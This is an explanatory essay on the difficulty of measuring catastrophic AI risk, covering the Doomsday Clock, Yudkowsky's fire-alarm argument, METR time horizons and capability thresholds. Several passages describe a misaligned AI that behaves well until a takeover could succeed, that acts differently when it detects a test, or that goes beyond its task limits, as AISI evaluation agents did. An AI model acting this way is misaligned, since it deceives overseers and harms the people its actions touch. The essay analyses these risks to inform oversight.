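Scientists who had helped to build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit media organisation, in 1945. In 1947 it put a clock on the cover of its new magazine, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight and midnight representing catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that position because "it looked good to my eye", according to a copy of the Bulletin's explanation on Transcend.

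At first Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided when to move the Doomsday Clock's hands, after talking to scientists and other experts. Since his death in 1973, a Science and Security Board of nuclear, climate and technology specialists has decided. CNN (2018) reported that the board met every June and November and asked whether humanity was safer or at greater risk compared with the previous year and with the clock's whole history. It also consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The board has no formula for setting the time, and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, says in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that it doesn't get the time by feeding data into computers.

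On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board mainly blames the major powers for becoming more aggressive and abandoning cooperation. The statement describes AI largely as making other dangers worse. The board worries that people could use AI to design new pathogens, that armed forces are building it into their operations, and that it will flood public debate with false information. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer companion text, adds that commanders could come to rely too heavily on opaque AI systems when making decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither text discusses AI systems escaping human control.

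That emphasis may change. In September 2026 Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who works with the Bulletin, called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the power of the atom, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But the board announces the time each January, so the clock still reflects its judgment from the start of the year.

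#### Does the clock measure anything?

Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a blog post from around January 2016, argues that the Doomsday Clock measures only how worried the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is. Nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a "minute" on the clock has no fixed meaning. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, wouldn't reveal exactly how the board reached its decision, but he agreed that the time wasn't the result of an equation and called it the best judgement of top experts. The post also raised the possibility that the board, with so few minutes left, would have to start moving the hands by seconds. The board later did so, and the last four settings in the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* are 100, 90, 89 and 85 seconds.

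That history also supports the objection because it lists no move for the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The crisis was over in less than two weeks. The next move came in 1963, when the board's predecessors turned the hands back because the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a test ban. The clock seems to follow the general state of world politics and can miss the most dangerous moments.

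The Bulletin's explanation on Transcend compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results and symptoms, then makes a diagnosis. This is a fair answer to the complaint that there is no formula, since experts often know more than they can put into one, but it doesn't explain how to check the board's judgment. Other people can compare a doctor's diagnosis with what happened to the patient. The board never states a probability, so nobody can say whether 85 seconds was too pessimistic.

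The clock is, however, an excellent picture. Anyone can understand it in a second, and it makes headlines around the world. But its single pair of hands represents nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI all at once. Most people see only the clock and don't read the statement that explains it, so when the hands move, they can't tell which danger grew or what to do about it.

#### Clocks for AI alone

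IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024. It covers only AI, which helps with attribution. IMD says the clock tracks how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they work, and how far they can act on the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons. IMD (2025) announced that the clock had moved nine minutes closer to midnight in its first year, to 20 minutes. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026.

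The 18 minutes for AI and the 85 seconds for the world in general can't be meaningfully compared, because the two groups of experts chose their own scales and neither scale has a unit. The longer time for AI therefore doesn't show that AI is a less urgent problem.

### Measuring a cause, measuring harm and displaying a judgement

People who measure the cause of a harm can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. But they need a theory to connect the measurement to the harm, and opponents can attack the theory while accepting the measurement. A CO2 reading of 313 ppm was alarming only to someone who knew that CO2 traps heat and expected emissions to grow.

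A count of harm takes much less theory to interpret, so it persuades people quickly. It works as a warning only if the harm comes in stages and the early stages are survivable. COVID killed millions of people, but it infected them over months and years, so one week's count could change what people did the next. A count of global nuclear wars would have been zero every day since 1945, and the first increase would come too late to be useful.

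Expert judgement can cover dangers that have never happened and have no agreed measurement, and it can combine very different kinds of evidence. Its weakness is that people who don't trust the experts have no instrument to consult instead. Experts can reduce this problem by publishing their reasoning and giving probabilities for specific events by specific dates, so that others can check how accurate the forecasts were.

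The way a number is presented can mislead readers about what it measures. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls its Doomsday Clock a "universally recognized indicator", although its editor, John Mecklin, told Scientific American that it isn't really a metric. Readers could also misinterpret a graph of what AI systems can do. The graph measures a possible cause of harm, so anyone who presents it as evidence of danger also has to explain how greater capability would lead to the harm.

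## Why catastrophic AI risk has no direct measurement

Nobody can look up the current level of AI risk as they can look up the CO2 reading at Mauna Loa. This might be a temporary gap that a better instrument would fill, or it might follow from the kind of danger that AI poses. The argument for the second view has four premises:

1. Ozone loss was a physical quantity in the same causal chain as the harm people feared.
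2. An AI catastrophe need not build up through small, visible amounts of the same harm.
3. The things researchers can measure, such as a model's capability or its behaviour in tests, bear on the harm only through a disputed theory.
4. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

If all four are true, no current measurement relates to AI catastrophe the way ozone readings relate to ultraviolet exposure. The argument is only about measurement, so it could be sound even if a catastrophe were very unlikely.

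### Ozone readings and ultraviolet light

Anyone who knows how much ozone is overhead can estimate how much UV-B will reach the ground. As a rule of thumb, each 1% drop in ozone lets through slightly more than 1% more of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn. By that rule, the fall over Halley Bay from about 300 Dobson units to below 200 let through at least 60% more of this light on a clear day with the sun at the same height.

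The harm from ozone loss was also a projection, since nobody had yet seen the extra skin cancers that the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast. But the forecasters could draw on data from people who had already received different doses of ultraviolet light. Fair-skinned people who live nearer the equator get more ultraviolet light and more skin cancer, which gave scientists an idea of what a higher dose would do elsewhere. Forecasters cannot make a similar comparison for AI takeover, because no country has experienced an AI takeover.

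The ozone hole surprised atmospheric modellers because their models were badly wrong about how chlorine would affect ozone. That mistake doesn't necessarily mean they understood ozone as poorly as researchers understand AI. The scientists at Halley Bay measured ozone itself, so they found the loss without needing to know its cause.

Someone who had only the chlorine measurements and the models of 1984 would have seen little cause for alarm. AI researchers are in roughly that position today. They can measure growing capability, which is a possible cause of harm, but they have no second measurement, closer to the harm itself, that they could use to check whether their theory is wrong.

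### Whether small harms would come first

An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might have a reason to behave well while people could still shut it down, because an early attempt to take control would probably fail and the developers would then correct the system. If it acted only when it was likely to succeed, there would be no small takeovers before a large one. Misuse could be just as abrupt, since a group building a biological weapon with AI's help might harm nobody until it released the weapon.

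These scenarios show only that a catastrophe could happen without smaller ones before it. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, expect something more gradual. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as an erosion of human oversight that is already under way. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and eventually act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

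Tkeshelashvili and two co-authors propose five severity levels to help policymakers decide when to step in. At level 3, the problem is serious, but people can still reverse it. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, and the AI system may be hiding what it does.

A scale like this is a sensible attempt at an indicator, but it differs from an ozone series in two ways. Its levels have an order but no unit, so nobody can say whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. It also depends on people noticing misbehaviour, so it becomes less reliable once concealment starts, which is also when the danger becomes hard to reverse. Tkeshelashvili herself says the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control so gradual that nobody notices it.

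Small failures might still be evidence of the risk of large ones if both had the same causes. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. If the agents overstepped because their training had rewarded finishing a task more than staying within its limits, the same flaw in a much more capable agent could do far more damage.

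That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. AISI notes that the circumstances of the incidents differed, so even the small failures may not have a common cause. Industrial safety offers a discouraging precedent. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken improving injury rates at its US refineries as a sign that it was managing the risk of major accidents. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had been mistaken.

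A count of AI incidents would tend to rise as people used more agents, even if each agent became safer.

### From a test result to a catastrophe

Measurements can sometimes help people anticipate sudden harm. A bridge may collapse without partly collapsing first, but engineers can measure the cracks and close it in time because they agree on how cracks weaken steel. AI researchers also have many measurements, but they agree much less about what those measurements imply.

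Researchers can estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They can also stage demonstrations, which test whether a model can or will misbehave. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's results as coming from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

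Several more things have to happen before a capable model causes a catastrophic loss of control. In one scenario, the model acquires goals its developers did not intend, and they fail to notice or correct them. The model then acts on those goals against people's wishes, and nobody stops it before the harm becomes catastrophic.

Two researchers can accept the same test result and disagree about all four of these steps. Suppose one gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four chances gives a risk of about 6%. If the other gives each step a 10% chance, the risk is 0.01%, about 600 times lower. A new capability score may barely narrow this gap, because most of the disagreement is about what happens after a model becomes capable.

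The Keeling curve depends on a theory too, but physicists could test in a laboratory whether CO2 absorbs heat. Nobody can reproduce a global loss of control over AI in a laboratory, and the results of a smaller experiment may not hold at full scale.

This dispute may not last. If researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, they would have a measurement much closer to the harm. Institutions might still be slow to accept it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recalls that the French Academy of Sciences confidently rejected the idea of meteorites in the late eighteenth century, and reversed its position only after too many had fallen to deny. The commentary asks what evidence would compel regulators to act if an AI system began to behave strategically. A government could usefully answer that question before it has such evidence.

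### Tests that a model can recognise

AISI reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

A test can become much less informative if dangerous models recognise it, as an invented example shows. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Safe models pass their test 95% of the time, and dangerous models pass 20% of the time if they can't recognise it. A pass then lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous to about 2%. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing. A fail would also be weaker evidence, raising the chance to 18% instead of 64%.

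An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas measuring ozone doesn't change it. The closest parallel in the ozone case was satellite software that rejected very low readings as errors, but scientists could go back to the stored data once they knew about the problem. Evaluators have no record of how a model would have behaved if it hadn't detected the test.

Misbehaviour may also become harder to catch as models improve. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

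The conclusion therefore holds for now, mainly because the theory is disputed. An accepted theory would let researchers make good use of indirect measurements even if the harm arrived suddenly. Without one, a test result can justify precautions but can't settle how much danger there is.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no dramatic event in AI research would convince everyone at once that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. AGI means, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the US non-profit where Yudkowsky works, publicised the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. Whether people would get an agreed sign that AGI was near is a narrower question than whether they could measure the risk from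 it.

He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a small room filling in a questionnaire while white smoke came through a vent in the wall. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

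Only three of the eight groups reported the smoke, far fewer than the behaviour of the lone students would suggest. If each of the three students in a group had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 64.

The experimenters also put one student at a time with actors who were told to ignore the smoke. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' finding that only one student in ten reported it. The other nine kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes.

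Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees only calm faces. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

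Yudkowsky thought every sign of approaching AGI would be like the smoke, because someone could always explain it away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that computers were improving and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. He found AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go, more worrying because its methods were more general, but a sceptic could still say that Go had turned out to be easy.

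Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it, but Yudkowsky chose them with hindsight, and they don't show how often this happens.

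A survey of 352 AI researchers gives Yudkowsky firmer support. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others answered a very similar question about every task, and the figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky blamed social pressure to give respectable answers. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that the first group had already dated the automation of several individual occupations and wanted to put the last one later. On either explanation, the wording changed the forecast by 77 years, so such surveys should not be treated as measurements.

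### How far the experiment reaches

The smoke experiment was small, and people can behave differently in other emergencies. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed the research on whether people help less when others are present. According to the summary of the evidence in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and the presence of others can make someone more likely to help. The article also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression or violence.

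This limits what the experiment can show about clear danger. But the smoke is still a better comparison for AI than a street fight, because a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, while the argument over AI is largely about whether there is an emergency at all.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who had helped run large surveys of AI experts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disagreed that they need a fire alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms don't reliably overcome that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with calm actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks that when fire alarms do get people out of a building, it is often because the noise wakes them or because a school or fire brigade has told them to leave.

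Grace's alternative is gradual escalation, in which one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. She thinks societies deal with many large risks this way, including ozone depletion. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that CFCs were destroying ozone, and national bans followed. A smaller group had already become worried and investigated without waiting for everyone to agree.

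Those early bans support Grace's argument, but they are weaker support for what she says about speed, because governments agreed to international cuts only after scientists had found the ozone hole. She admits in a footnote that she expects coordinated action on AI to come too late.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Beyond fire alarms* pointed out that both sides could be right, since natural fire alarms may be rare for every kind of risk, and their rarity may be a serious problem for all of them.

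Hiroshima suggests that common knowledge of a danger isn't enough to make countries agree on what to do. Grace calls the bombing a fairly natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but says it wasn't clear what the equivalent of leaving the building during a fire alarm would be. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949.

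### Which predictions events have tested

Yudkowsky's main prediction was that no unmistakable, generally accepted sign would appear before someone had a working AGI. He would be wrong if such a sign appeared earlier, but nobody can confirm his prediction until AGI exists.

The record so far supports his view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists milestones that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation), creating art and driving cars. AI has reached all of them, and none led to widespread agreement that AGI was about to arrive.

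Yudkowsky also imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, so sceptics can no longer use those arguments, though some have presumably found others, as he expected. One later commenter on his essay said that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked whether it was already an AGI.

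Yudkowsky drew a narrower forecast from a conference panel by challenging it to name the least impressive thing AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to. The best systems then scored 50–60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80–90% in that time. Within months, one system had scored up to 70%. The forecast seems to have held for two years, but only just, because a system had reached about 90% by mid-2019. An expert can evidently be right about such a deadline and still give very little warning.

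Events have better supported Grace's view about embarrassment. Leaders of AI companies now warn publicly about the dangers of their own products, and the British government employs a large team to test them. Worrying about AI became respectable without any single event that settled the matter.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", which holds that an institution incompetent enough to ignore one clear warning will probably mishandle the next. AISI's response to its own incident is slight evidence that the law does not hold for every institution. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of the work. But AISI exists to study AI risk, so it was more likely than most institutions to respond well, and better containment of tests does not show whether the models are safe.

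Grace's most practical suggestion was that people who want a fire alarm should build one by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, persuading authorities to accept them and agreeing on precautions for when a model reaches them. Several AI companies have since published policies roughly like this, tying certain test results to stronger safeguards, but the companies set the thresholds themselves and can revise them. IST's severity levels could serve the same purpose if governments decided beforehand what they would do at each level. Such a threshold wouldn't measure the risk, but it would give officials a reason to act without having to be the first to look frightened.

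## Capability trend graphs

Before benchmarks can trigger precautions, as Grace suggested, people have to agree on what to measure. The best-known candidate is a graph from METR, a Californian research non-profit that aims to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. The graph plots the time horizons of AI models against their release dates, and the points rise very steeply.

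### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps:

1. Choose tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Others took them minutes or hours, and the longest about 30 hours.
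2. Time skilled people. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates.
3. Run the models. Each model tries each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
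4. Fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. That length is the model's time horizon.

The curve gives the predicted chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the number of minutes the task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon in minutes, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, the predicted success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, about 80% on 12-minute tasks and about 20% on five-hour tasks.

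METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From about an hour to about a day

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was about two seconds.

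Both numbers have since changed a lot. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If a quantity doubles every n months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/n) each year. A seven-month doubling time therefore gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 10 times a year. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100.

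Progress sped up on other measures too. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, had already estimated tenfold growth a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

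#### Why the points don't join up

The horizons of 50 minutes in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 come from different sets of tasks. A line between them implies about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. That rate looks reasonable, but it mixes progress in AI with a change in the test.

Suppose a model completes half of the ten-hour tasks in an old set. Evaluators then write new tasks that also take people ten hours but have vaguer instructions, and the same model completes only a quarter of them. Its time horizon falls although the model is the same. Evaluators can measure this break by running the same models on both sets, but a reader who joins the points on the graph can't see it.

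Equal steps on the graph may not mean equal progress, even within one set of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will fit the old pattern.

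### Objections and METR's replies

#### Error bars

The horizon estimate for any single model is quite uncertain. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a different choice of tasks could have given very different horizons. The revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of error moves the estimates for all models up or down together and so barely affects the slope. It estimates a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

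An outside check supports that reply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times as uncertain too, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

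#### Why 50%?

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model's time horizon could be far shorter at high reliability than at 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also highlights the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to about 23 minutes at 99%. On METR's curve, where the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it would be about eight minutes. Neither number is reliable, but a model with a 27-hour horizon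 at 50% clearly isn't a dependable substitute for someone working for 27 hours.

A 50% success rate may be the more useful standard for judging danger, because an attacker can often try again. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

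#### Narrow tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs aren't like that, as METR stresses. It says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, and that its two-hour tasks are better understood as what a new hire could do in two hours. The time a task takes also depends heavily on who does it. When METR tested work on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

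Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them just as fast. METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

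Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work is far behind the trend. He compared extrapolated time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolations used scores on another index to estimate METR horizons, so the gap is better evidence against extrapolating from METR's graph than against METR's measurements. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the trend by only 18 months at the current pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is harder to dismiss.

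#### Running out of hard tasks

A test can't rank models that complete nearly all of its tasks. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. A month later METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR responded with the harder tasks in the November report, but it will soon need more. Four human attempts at a task that takes a working month, about 167 hours, would require 668 hours of work, more than a quarter of all the human time in the original study. If the current doubling time holds, models will go from 27-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks in less than ten months, so METR may struggle to time harder tasks quickly enough to stay ahead of the models.

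#### The lack of a natural scale

One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such a constant unit, so we can't say whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. Those scores rose by roughly equal steps while time horizons doubled, so the same progress looks explosive in hours and steady in ability points. Hours are easier to understand, but a time horizon that is ten times longer doesn't make a model "ten times more capable".

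#### Capability and danger

A longer time horizon could let a model carry out a longer attack or do more medical research. The graph would look the same whether or not developers had learned to control their models. Kwa and colleagues say only that they can't rule out the potential for catastrophic harm from AI with a one-month horizon.

METR studies risk separately, partly by looking inside companies, but it can't publish much of what it sees there. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The public can therefore check the capability graph much more easily than evidence that bears more closely on risk.

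Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure looks the most promising, because a loss of control would require poor oversight, among other failures. But the company chooses what to count and does the counting, so outsiders would have to check both.

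### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with a different shared measure, perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).

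If a model typically gives the piece of text that comes next a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. If that chance rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". In their version, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen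 to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has advantages over time horizons. Evaluators don't have to time people or keep inventing harder tasks, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is an excellent research tool. He published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit.

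The most important is that loss misses reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives Kaplan's figures, which include scores on an Anthropic index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
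| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Companies also calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

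These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone. Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they might appear from the exchange. oaoage says Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Capability thresholds as triggers for action

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company or government has promised to act. OpenAI's proposed limits would be such thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a related idea for legislation, a speed limit on AI's role in building its successors. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

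Capability thresholds have already led to action. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger security and stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons for Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold in its safety policy, but it could no longer rule that out. Acting without waiting for proof was a sensible way to use an uncertain measurement.

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to how capable the model will be, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

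Rapid growth makes it harder to set a threshold. Suppose experts agree that a one-month horizon would be dangerous without new safeguards, and those safeguards take a year to build. If horizons double every seven months, work on the safeguards has to start when models reach about 50 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it has to start at about 17 hours. Allowing for a 2.3-fold measurement error lowers the 17 hours to about seven.

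An early threshold like that will seem excessive to many people, because models at that level will have done nothing terrible. It would also do real harm if the experts were wrong about the danger. Governments could reduce that harm by requiring less burdensome steps first, such as outside testing, and saving a halt in development for a later threshold.

### Who responds to the graph?

The people most interested in METR's graph already follow AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it on X. The article also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will be a big deal. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the graph is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which governments use as a summary of the science.

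The graph has also reached general news. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), from the British local radio station Coast FM, said the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". This shows how a journalist described the graph, but not whether listeners became more worried.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian say that the graph helped prompt calls for a slowdown from people including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known example among politicians. Bengio had already been warning about AI for years, so the graph may have given him a better argument without changing his mind. Nguyen and Fithian also presume that it convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. An investor and a safety campaigner can agree about the trend but disagree about whether AI development should slow down.

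#### How people misread exponential growth

Ordinary readers may also underestimate what the graph implies because of exponential-growth bias, the tendency to expect something that keeps doubling to grow much more slowly than it will. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

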